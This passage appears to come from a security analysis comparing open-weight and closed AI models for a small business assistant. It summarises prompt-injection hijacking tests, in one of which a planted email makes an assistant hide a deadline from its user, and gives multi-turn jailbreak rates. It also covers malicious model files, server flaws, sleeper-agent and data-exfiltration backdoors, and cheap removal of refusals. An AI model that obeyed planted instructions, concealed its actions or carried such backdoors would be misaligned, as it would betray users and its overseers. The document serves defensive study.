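The agency's guard will miss some attacks, and the main model has to resist those by itself. To measure how well a model resists attacks, CAISI gives an agent an ordinary task, such as summarising emails, and hides an attacker's task in the material the agent has to read. If the agent carries out the attacker's task, CAISI counts it as hijacked.

The first results for open models were poor. In the September 2025 evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on the best American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords in the simulation. R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models tested. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights itself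 instead of using DeepSeek's service. The results therefore apply to a builder that hosts the model without adding protections.

GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI tried 31 public attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none hijacked it. CAISI then used an automated system that kept revising its attack until something worked. GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. That second test covered only one attacker task, repeated five times.

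The closed models in these tests had their vendors' system-level safeguards switched on, while the open models had none. The results fairly reflect what the agency would get if it downloaded GLM-5.2 and added no safeguards. They don't show how GLM-5.2 would compare if the agency added a guard, or how much of the closed models' advantage comes from the models themselves.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a much larger test, a public competition with prize money. The security company Gray Swan hosted it, and sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and several developers of closed models. In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. The open-weight Kimi K2 was in between, at 4.8%. Robustness depended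 more on which company trained the model than on how capable it was.

Almost all the scenarios also required the agent to hide what it had done. In one, a planted message got an email assistant to mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user saw a normal-looking answer. The travel agency therefore has to check the record of what the assistant did rather than rely on its replies.

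At those success rates, an attacker would need about 200 attempts on average to hijack Claude Opus 4.5 and about 21 to hijack Kimi K2. Real attackers would probably need more, because competitors could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Switching to a stronger model makes the agency safer, but an attacker can easily send 200 emails, so it still isn't safe to give the assistant free access to every booking.

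Where the model came from also affects how attackers can prepare. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks on robust models often work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who practises on an open model may therefore gain little against a strong closed one.

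Open models are also vulnerable to multi-turn attacks, in which a user leads the model towards a forbidden answer over several messages instead of asking for it at once. An attacker posing as a customer could try this on the travel agency in a long email exchange. The security company Cisco tested eight open models in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025). Single-prompt attacks succeeded 13% of the time on average. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 64% of the time, ranging from 25.86% to 92.78% depending on the model.

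Six months later, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, ran a similar test on 15 closed models. Their multi-turn results ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%, which overlaps with most of the range for open models:

| Model | Weights | Single prompt | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Open | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Open | 7.4% | 48.4% |
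| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Open | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.2% | 11.2% |

The two studies used different sets of prompts, so small differences between open and closed models are not meaningful. Cisco sells products that protect against these attacks. In the study of open models, another AI model judged which attacks had succeeded. Gemma's good multi-turn result may be partly due to its size, since a model with one billion parameters may fail to follow a long attack.

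Still, the best closed models are clearly harder to manipulate than typical open ones, but some open models resist manipulation better than some closed ones. Settings also affect resistance. Turning on reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on the closed model Grok 4.1 Fast by 45 percentage points. Dziemian and colleagues found a smaller effect with Kimi K2, where 30% of known hijacking attacks succeeded with reasoning and 35% without. Builders who self-host have to find out about such settings themselves.

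### What the agency gains

The agency has good reasons to accept some of this extra work. Customers' emails and passport numbers stay on its own server, so a breach at the vendor can't expose them. Anthropic admitted in its June statement that its 30-day retention rule "carries real costs" in its relations with customers.

The model also stays the same until the agency changes it, so the agency's earlier checks remain valid. But an attack that works today will keep working until somebody at the agency notices it.

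The strongest argument is that the agency can fit its safeguards to a narrow job. A general service answers chemists, novelists and security researchers, so its filters must distinguish good reasons for asking from bad ones in every subject. Anthropic says many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. A travel assistant never needs to discuss chemistry, and the agency can reject any email that isn't about a trip. It can do some of this on a closed service by putting its own filter in front of the vendor's model, but it can't loosen or retrain the vendor's filters.

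Self-hosting also protects the agency from losing its model suddenly, as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 and announced the suspension the same day. The order covered even foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. The government feared that hostile users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

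The government relaxed the controls 18 days later. Anthropic then restored access worldwide, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). About 100 American companies and agencies had regained access to Mythos the week before. Only switching to another model would have helped an ordinary customer abroad. IANS, a security advisory firm, reports in *Anthropic Shuts Off Access to Flagship AI Models After U.S. Order* (2026) that its experts saw an immediate risk for businesses that depend on one supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that blunt restrictions can also slow software patching and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

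This was a serious interruption, but Anthropic's customers could still use its older models, which the order didn't affect. An agency that had tested its assistant on one of those could have switched within hours. Keeping a tested open model in reserve would also have worked, and would cover a failure of the whole vendor. Self-hosting carries political risk too. If the US banned companies from using Chinese open-weight models, as officials were reportedly considering in July, an American agency would have to stop using them even though the files were still on its server.

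### Testing both versions of the assistant

Nearly all of these results come from testing parts separately, such as a guard without an assistant or a model without its usual filters. They don't show which version of the travel agency's assistant would lose more money to fraud. To find out, testers would have to build both versions in full, with the same tools and permissions, and attack each one.

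One version would use a closed model with the vendor's normal protections. The other would use open weights with a guard model and logging, set up by a small team on a realistic budget, perhaps two people for two weeks. The same attackers would spend the same amount of time on each version and could adapt their attacks as they went. The testers would count stolen refunds and leaked records. They would also count the staff hours each version needed and the harmless emails it delayed, because otherwise a product that blocked every email would score best.

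The testers should also run both models without added safeguards, to see how much protection comes from the models themselves. Running both versions again with loose permissions would show how much the agency's own rules contribute. To measure how much it helps that the vendor can see attacks on many customers, the testers could set up 20 mock agencies on the closed service and attack them one after another. If the vendor's monitoring works against this kind of fraud, the attacks should fail more often by the twentieth agency than at the first. A second round three months later would show whether the small team had kept its software and filters up to date.

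If both versions lost about the same amount under tight permissions, the agency could reasonably choose between them based on privacy, price and control. If the self-hosted version lost much more, the agency would have to weigh those losses against the risk of another order like the one in June.

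## Risks in the model files and the software that runs them

To host its own assistant, the travel agency has to download a model and install a program to run it. Attackers can hide ordinary malware in the model's files or exploit flaws in the program. They can also plant behaviour in the weights, which is much harder to find. A customer of a closed service downloads neither the model nor the program, but has to trust that the vendor has avoided the same problems.

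### Files that run code

Weights are only numbers, but the file that stores them can also contain harmful code. For years developers commonly saved weights in pickle, a general format for storing Python objects. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, explains that a pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the stored objects as well as the data. Python carries out those instructions when it opens the file, so whoever wrote the file can run any code they like on the computer that opens it.

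In March 2026, a supposed Qwen2 model on Hugging Face contained only 10.2 kilobytes of pickle data and no real weights. Loading it gave an attacker remote control of the machine. People downloaded it 108 times in three days. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reports that the site's scanners either found nothing wrong or hadn't finished. Hugging Face's pickle scanner relies on lists of allowed and forbidden instructions, and *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out that such lists are never complete.

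The main replacement is safetensors, a format that stores the model's numbers and a short description of them, but no instructions for a computer to run. *PickleBall* (2025) cites a 2023 audit of the safetensors software by the security company Trail of Bits. Another format, GGUF, is popular for compressed models that run on ordinary computers.

These formats solve only part of the problem. A GGUF file usually includes a chat template, a small script that arranges messages in the layout the model expects. In April, CERT/CC reported that one function in the inference server SGLang ran these scripts without restrictions, so an attacker could use a malicious GGUF file to take over the server. Some models also come with their own Python code, which the server runs if the builder allows it, and storing the weights in a safe format doesn't protect against that code.

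### Impostors and altered copies

A builder can also download a fake model. In May, an account named Open-OSS published a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open model, with the description copied from the original. It included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The fake topped Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though The Hacker News (2026) reports suspicions that the attacker had inflated the numbers. If so, popularity is a poor sign that a model is genuine. Six more repositories carried similar malware, including one named after DeepSeek V4 Pro.

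Such files seem to be rare. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 26 a project called malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Among the 226,310 that held GGUF files, it found five malicious ones, or about one in 45,000. People had downloaded those five 2,428 times. The scan could only find the kinds of malware it looked for, so there may be more. All five offered "uncensored" models, which are copies altered to remove refusals, so a builder who downloaded only from the original developers would have avoided them.

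Two of the five poisoned models had a Windows trojan after the last block of weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the publisher later changed the chat template so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and run the trojan. The command does nothing unless something runs it, but an agent with permission to run commands might. The other three gave coding agents instructions to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

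AI agents can now produce malicious models themselves. In November, the security company JFrog found an agent publishing fake Llama models that stole passwords and keys. The agent had tested the first model on its own machine and so posted its own keys online, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

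Compression creates a less obvious risk, because testing the original model doesn't show that a compressed copy is safe. Researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously once converted to GGUF, a file format often used for compressed models. Many builders use a copy that someone else compressed.

### Behaviour planted in training

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. An attacker can create one by adding examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour to the training data. No malware scanner will find it, because the backdoor only changes the values of the model's weights slightly.

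Poisoning a model takes surprisingly few planted documents. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

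Anyone can publish 250 web pages, but getting them into a developer's training data and past its filters is harder. Teaching a model to steal passport numbers might also take many more examples than teaching it to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. It is also unclear whether 250 pages would be enough for a model with trillions of parameters.

A trigger can also arise without an attacker. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously flawed code 19% of the time when prompts contained no trigger words, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this was an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. A company that tested R1 only on ordinary programming tasks would have missed the increase.

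The most worrying backdoor for the travel agency would use the assistant's tools. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes models trained to send out users' data when two or three particular words appear together. The triggers worked more than 96% of the time, and the models' scores on an ordinary benchmark fell by less than 1%.

The triggers sometimes activated by accident. A two-word trigger in gpt-oss-20b activated on 0.2% of general questions. At that rate, the agency's 2,000 daily emails would cause about four unexplained attempts to send data each day. The agency might notice these in its network logs even though the model had passed every test. Longer triggers activated by accident less often.

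Open-weight models give attackers more opportunities to add a backdoor. Casper and colleagues point out that these models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, and that any participant can add one. If the agency uses a copy of Qwen that one stranger fine-tuned and another compressed, it is trusting both strangers as well as Alibaba.

### Looking for the trigger

There are far too many possible inputs to find a backdoor reliably by trying them and watching for strange behaviour. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token triggers and a million billion three-token ones. At 1,000 tests a second, trying all the two-token triggers would take about four months, and trying all the three-token ones would take about 32,000 years.

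The trigger may also be a condition rather than a phrase. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A tester in 2023 could have missed it, having no particular reason to try prompts that gave the year as 2024.

Passing a test therefore shows only how a model behaves on inputs like those in the test. If the agency tries 5,000 ordinary emails and the model handles them all correctly, the agency can be fairly confident that the model would mishandle fewer than 0.06% of such emails. But an attacker who knows the trigger will put it in an email on purpose, so the trigger's rarity in ordinary emails offers no protection.

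Newer methods search for triggers more cleverly, and some work well on small models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger in the weights without running the model. It correctly named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters each. It failed when Khilar trained models specifically to evade it, although traces of the trigger remained in the weights. Khilar explains this failure but has no fix.

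Another backdoor detection method needs only the model's replies, and feeds each one back in as the next prompt in the hope that the model will eventually output its own trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) found triggers in 2.16% of rounds this way, compared with 0.83% from repeating the same prompt. On clean models, feeding replies back gave two false alarms in 1,185 rounds.

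If those rates held for every model, 100 rounds would expose a backdoor 89% of the time and wrongly flag a clean model 16% of the time. But the detection rate ranged from 7% of rounds for Qwen-3 to zero for one of the six models, so more rounds may not help.

Error rates are also high for a detector built for diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 5.2% to 7.6% on clean models. As with guard models, most of the detector's alarms will be false if attacks are rare.

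Backdoors with complicated triggers are harder to catch. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared several ways to detect inputs that set off a backdoor. All of them worked well on a simple trigger that the model had learned thoroughly, but the usual methods were less effective on one that depended on context. The largest model in the simple-trigger test had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open models.

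### Flaws in inference servers

An attacker who finds a flaw in the inference server may not need to tamper with the model. Three popular servers are vLLM, SGLang and Ollama, and all three had serious flaws in 2026. Some examples, with the CVE numbers that identify publicly recorded flaws:

| Server | Record | What the attacker has to do | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | CVE-2026-22807 | Get the builder to load a malicious model | 0.14.0 |
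| vLLM | CVE-2026-22778 | Send a malicious image | 0.14.1 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-27893 | Get the builder to load a malicious model | 0.18.0 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-5760 | Get the builder to load a malicious model | 0.5.11 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-15969 | Reach the server over a network | No fix when published on July 30 |
| Ollama | CVE-2026-7482 | Reach the server over a network | 0.17.1 |

vLLM has a setting that is meant to stop models from running their own code, but it has repeatedly failed to do so. Tenable's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026) records that one step in loading a model ignored the setting, so a malicious model could run code as soon as the server started. The January fix missed two model families, including Kimi K2.5, for which vLLM always allowed such code. NVD's *CVE-2026-4944*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, calls this an incomplete fix. Builders needed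 version 0.18.0 to close that gap, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*. Version 0.22.0 closed yet another, which affected only servers running Python in a mode that skips certain checks, as NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* explains.

Attackers could exploit the image flaw even when the model itself was safe. When someone sent vLLM a broken image, the error message revealed a memory address. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* estimates that this cut the guesses needed to find the right place in memory from four billion to about eight. Combined with a flaw in an image-decoding library, the leak could let the sender run code on the server. An agency that let customers upload passport photos and passed the error messages back to them would have been exposed.

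Attackers sometimes replace an entire library. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to Python's main public package index. Preview versions of PyTorch, which is widely used to build and run models, relied on a package with the same name. For about five days, people who installed those versions on Linux got the malicious package, which collected login keys and other files.

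SGLang's record in 2026 was particularly poor. CERT/CC published five notes on it between March and July, covering 14 flaws, and only the first note came with a fix. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* indicates that a later version fixed the flaw reported in April. Many of the other flaws again involved pickle, which parts of the server used to exchange messages. Anyone who could reach those parts over a network could send a malicious message and run code. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) warns that one of those parts accepted connections from any network by default.

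By late July, SGLang's maintainers had begun replacing pickle, but CERT/CC found that the server still used it by default. One of the July flaws also let attackers copy the weights. That would matter if the agency had fine-tuned Qwen on customer records, but not if it runs the public version.

### Servers left open to the internet

An attacker can use the Ollama flaw to steal data from any vulnerable server they can reach. They send Ollama a GGUF file that is labeled as containing more data than it does. Ollama reads past the end of the file's data into other parts of its memory and saves what it finds in a new model, which the attacker then makes Ollama upload elsewhere. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7482*, neither sending the file nor triggering the upload requires a login, and the stolen memory can include other users' conversations and passwords for other services.

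By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Many people change this setting so colleagues can use Ollama too, and they may open it to the whole internet by mistake. Ollama's example for Docker, a common tool for packaging software, also opens the server to other machines, and a popular Linux firewall doesn't block traffic from them.

On November 10, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers, and 4,209 of them (54.8%) showed signs that strangers had used them. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that 1,817 servers listed models loaded from a bare internet address, which would have told the owner of that address that the server accepted commands. On 55 servers, model names contained coded paths to sensitive files such as password lists, which shows what the intruders wanted but doesn't prove that they got it.

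The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports a much higher count from researchers at Cyera, who estimated in May that the Ollama flaw affected more than 300,000 servers. Rapid7 counted only servers that it found open on one day, which may explain part of the difference.

Censys, a company that maps the internet, found nearly 268,000 public systems running 44 kinds of AI software in July, up 63% in nine months. Most of these weren't inference servers, and Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, notes that the count doesn't show how many an attacker could break into. Few owners seem to add a login. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that a September study found logins on only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI services.

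Attackers quickly find servers exposed to the internet. For *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, Lenhard (2026) set up 14 decoy servers and received the first malicious request within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Only about 6% of the addresses sent requests for a model to generate text, and most requests only checked what was on the server. The agency can avoid nearly all of this traffic by keeping its inference server off the public internet and letting only its gateway reach it.

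### What each check establishes

| Check | What it establishes | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The file is identical to the one the checksum describes | That the original file was safe |
| Signature | Someone with a particular key approved the file | That this person is honest and kept the key safe |
| Malware scan | The file contains nothing the scanner recognises | That there are no new tricks or backdoors in the weights |
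| Isolation | Malicious code can reach only what the builder allows | That there is no malicious code |
| Behavioural test | The model behaved well on the inputs tried | How it behaves on a trigger nobody tried |

A checksum is a short code calculated from the whole file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the code. If the agency gets both the file and the checksum from Hugging Face, an intruder there could replace both. The July break-in there, described in Fadilpašić's *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (2026), shows that this is plausible.

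A signature is better because an intruder would also need the developer's private key. But a signature would have helped with the fake Privacy Filter only if the builder had checked that the key belonged to OpenAI.

Isolation is the most useful of these checks for a small business, because it works even if the others miss something. If the agency runs the model on a machine that can't open connections to the internet, a file like March's fake Qwen2 can't connect to its attacker. A backdoor can still make the assistant misuse its permissions, for example by sending emails, so limiting those permissions matters as much here as it does against agent hijacking.

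An agency that rents access to open weights must also trust the host's files and software. Some hosts use protected hardware that produces an attestation, a signed certificate identifying the exact code that is running. An attestation doesn't prove that the code is free of flaws. In a recent test, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI hosts and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, then disconnected three hosts. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that one of the three apparently ran models only on protected hardware.

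### Trusting a closed vendor instead

Customers of a closed service can't do most of these checks. They can't verify the weights against a checksum or search them for a trigger as Khilar did, and they usually can't see which server software the vendor runs. They can test the model's behaviour, but the vendor may change the model afterwards.

Poisoned training data can affect closed models too. Anthropic, which helped run the study of 250 documents, trains on text from the public web, as do other closed developers. A vendor can withdraw a model once it discovers a backdoor, but until then the backdoor would affect every customer using that model.

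Outside researchers can examine open-weight models more thoroughly than closed ones. CrowdStrike ran R1's weights itself, so it could tell that the flawed code came from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's service. But researchers can't check for planted documents without the training data.

Attestation could give customers of closed models some of the same assurance. Miller reports that OpenAI is testing an attestation service that would let customers check which code handles their prompts. They would still have to trust OpenAI's account of how it trained the model.

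### Evidence that would show which risk is larger

For a small builder today, malicious files and badly secured servers look like a bigger danger than backdoors planted in a model. The 2026 attacks described above used ordinary malware or open servers, whereas the researchers in the detection studies created the backdoors they tested. This comparison is biased, however, because a successful backdoor might go unnoticed for years.

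To compare the security of open and closed models, investigators would need to record the cause of each incident at companies that host their own models and at similar companies that use closed services. They would also need to count incidents per thousand companies, include breaches at the vendors, and separate flaws in the model from mistakes in the company's own application. If self-hosting companies had many more incidents, and most came from servers left open or late updates, better installation defaults would remove much of the difference.

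Planted behaviour needs a different test, in which one team puts backdoors in some of a set of large models and other teams try to find them. Half of the searching teams would have the weights, and the other half would have only the access a closed service gives its customers. If the teams with the weights found many more backdoors without raising more false alarms, open models would have a security advantage. If neither group found many, builders would have to trust the developer whether the model was open or closed. Closed vendors could then give builders more reason to trust them by letting independent auditors inspect their training data and search their weights.

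## Whether safeguards can survive the release of the weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without filters or monitoring, so any safeguard against misuse has to be in the weights. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests it knows how to answer, or they can try to stop it from learning the answers.

Refusals don't last once a model's weights are released. Anthropic removed nearly all of GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400. Teaching a model knowledge it lacks is harder than removing its refusals, but the best evidence for this comes from small models and one area of biology. The finding probably doesn't carry over well to hacking.

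### What released models refuse

In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten exploit-building tasks. The framing probably explains the difference. Because many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses, CAISI gave each malicious request a clearly harmful or unauthorised purpose. The exploit tasks stated no such purpose, and GLM-5.2 never objected to them, though it could send up to 300 messages on each. Criminals have no reason to state a harmful purpose, so the exploit tasks are the better guide to misuse.

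Public jailbreaks did little to help attackers get useful answers from GLM-5.2. CAISI counted the relevant details in the model's answers to malicious hacking requests, and even the most effective jailbreak tended to lower that number. A prompt strange enough to get past the refusals may also make it harder for the model to answer well.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI scored only whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, so some of the answers may have been wrong. As in the hijacking tests, the American models had their vendors' classifiers switched on.

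UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build exploits or attack a simulated company network. Their joint assessment covered only hacking, so it doesn't show how the model handles biology.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic measured how easily an attacker could get past GLM-5.3's refusals. In simulated attacks, simple techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the success rate for each technique: 64% for prompting alone, 92% for a technique that requires control over how the model runs, and 100% for editing the weights. Anthropic made 50 attempts with each technique, so the true rate for prompting could be anywhere from about 50% to 76%.

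The same prompts failed against Claude, and Anthropic's customers can't use the other two techniques because they have neither the weights nor enough control over the service. The test compared a service that has safeguards around the model with weights run without such safeguards, so it doesn't show how much of Claude's resistance comes from its training. Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 are consistent with those of CAISI and Irregular, which also found that GLM models accepted hacking work when it was presented as a technical task.

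### Why testing with prompts understates the danger

A tester who tries 30 jailbreaks learns what the best of those 30 can do. An attacker can try the same 30, invent new ones, retrain the model or edit its weights. If P is the set of prompts the tester tried and A is everything an attacker could do, then

most harm found using P ≤ most harm possible using A

because P is part of A. The attacker can always copy the tester's best attack and may find a much better one. CAISI says that its own prompt tests give only a lower bound for this reason, and it didn't test any copies with the refusals removed.

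Prompt tests can also understate what an attacker could get a closed model to do, but by less. The vendor doesn't give customers access to the weights, so an attacker is mostly limited to trying other prompts. A good result on a prompt test is therefore more reassuring for a closed model than for an open one.

As released, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. After Anthropic edited the weights, it refused between 2% and 12%, according to Vonk, and did no worse on science questions. The work took about 2,200 hours of GPU time. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, at a cost of $1,200.

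Refusals are easy to remove because developers usually add them late in training, on top of abilities the model already has. Removing them leaves those abilities intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the effect of such late training as a "wrapper".

Most attackers don't have to do this work themselves, because they can download a model that someone else has altered. A safeguard that would stop 99 attackers out of 100 therefore fails if the hundredth publishes a copy. Altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, and people had already retrained thousands of other open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

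Someone who downloads an altered copy still needs hardware that can run it. GLM-5.3 is too large for a laptop, so its users have to own or rent data-centre hardware. People who download altered copies also risk getting malware, since the five poisoned models found in the November scan of Hugging Face were all advertised as uncensored. These obstacles are much smaller for an organised criminal group than for a teenager working alone.

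As Vonk points out, whatever refusals Z.ai added during its two-week delay before publishing the weights also turned out to be removable.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals won't reveal something the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they first filtered out documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon.

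The researchers began with a list of suspicious terms that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data. This check took little compute and cleared about 92% of the documents in the main training phase. The strictest version of the filter removed all the rest.

A term list also catches many harmless documents, since an article about flu vaccines may mention pathogens several times. For a second version, the researchers ran the flagged documents from the final phase of training through a small classifier. It classified nearly half of them as harmless, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

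The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions cover subjects close to weapons work, such as how viruses mutate, but the answers aren't dangerous in themselves. The filtered models did poorly on this test but matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and 300 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best defences added after training.

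That is the strongest published result for any safeguard in this section, but the attack used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training. Casper and colleagues estimate that retraining a model for thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding the text could be harder, because 300 million tokens is roughly 2,000 books if none of it is repeated, and few people have that much specialised biology text. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much this would hinder an attacker.

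The test is also limited. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it got half of the WMDP-Bio questions right. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about a quarter right, which leaves only 25 percentage points between knowing nothing and knowing as much as the unfiltered model. The researchers also didn't train the models to act as chatbots or agents, so the study can't show how much practical help a filtered model would give someone.

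The result may not hold for a model with trillions of parameters. Larger models learn more from each example, so they might pick up a dangerous subject from the few documents that a filter misses, or relearn it from much less text. They might also work out some of it from harmless material. A developer may not discover that a filter was too weak until after a long and expensive training run.

Filtering also hurts some honest users. A model that knows little about how viruses mutate will be less useful to a vaccine researcher. Filtering didn't harm unrelated abilities, so the travel agency wouldn't notice a difference.

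### When the attacker supplies the missing text

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, which was a serious weakness. If an attacker pastes in a scientific paper, or connects the model to a search tool that finds one, the model can use the paper to answer questions even though its training data contained nothing similar.

The vendor of a closed model could watch for this and block it, but with an open model, the attacker chooses the documents and the tools.

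O'Brien and colleagues tried to close this gap with circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It worked well alongside filtering because it made the model worse at using dangerous text in the prompt. But every defence they tested failed when the attacker retrained the model before supplying the text.

They also tried training models on invented documents, but report that they couldn't get this to work well at scale. Other researchers have used such documents to teach models false information about dangerous procedures, so that a model asked for help gives instructions that fail. Casper and colleagues note that planted beliefs often don't carry over reliably to new questions and can affect the model's other beliefs.

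Filtering may still be useful against someone who doesn't know what to look for. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field, and a model trained without virology data may search for virology papers as badly as a novice. Casper and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether this happens in large models. If it does, filtering would protect most against amateurs, who are also the people a capable model would help most.

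### Why hacking is harder to filter out

In 2026 Moonshot tried to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from its training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), but remained well above its predecessor's 33%.

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, raising its failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor. An attacker who could try each task twice would more than make up for the loss if the attempts were independent, because the model would fail both only about 4% of the time.

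Moonshot deserves some credit for accepting a lower score on a test where its competitors advertise high ones. But the result suggests that most of the model's hacking ability didn't come from the material Moonshot removed.

A model's ability to build exploits most likely comes from general programming knowledge. Someone who knows in detail how a browser manages memory and can find out why a program crashes already has much of what they need to build an exploit. The same knowledge appears in textbooks, bug reports and ordinary code. A developer can't remove it without making the model bad at programming, and programming is what most customers want it for.

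Facts about a particular virus, by contrast, appear in a fairly small number of documents, which often contain recognisable terms, and a model can't easily work them out from the rest of biology. A model can lose them and still write good software or answer questions about photosynthesis.

Models may also relearn hacking more easily than biology. Software such as ExploitBench can check automatically whether an exploit works, so an attacker can train a model by trial and error, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, without collecting thousands of books. Checking an answer in biology requires laboratory work.

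Studies of filtering in other areas have had similar results. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering. It does little to stop simple behaviour such as producing insults or complying with harmful requests, which a model can pick up again quickly. It has also worked poorly for very narrow scientific topics. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it would work for hacking, because the skills used for attack and defence are so closely connected.

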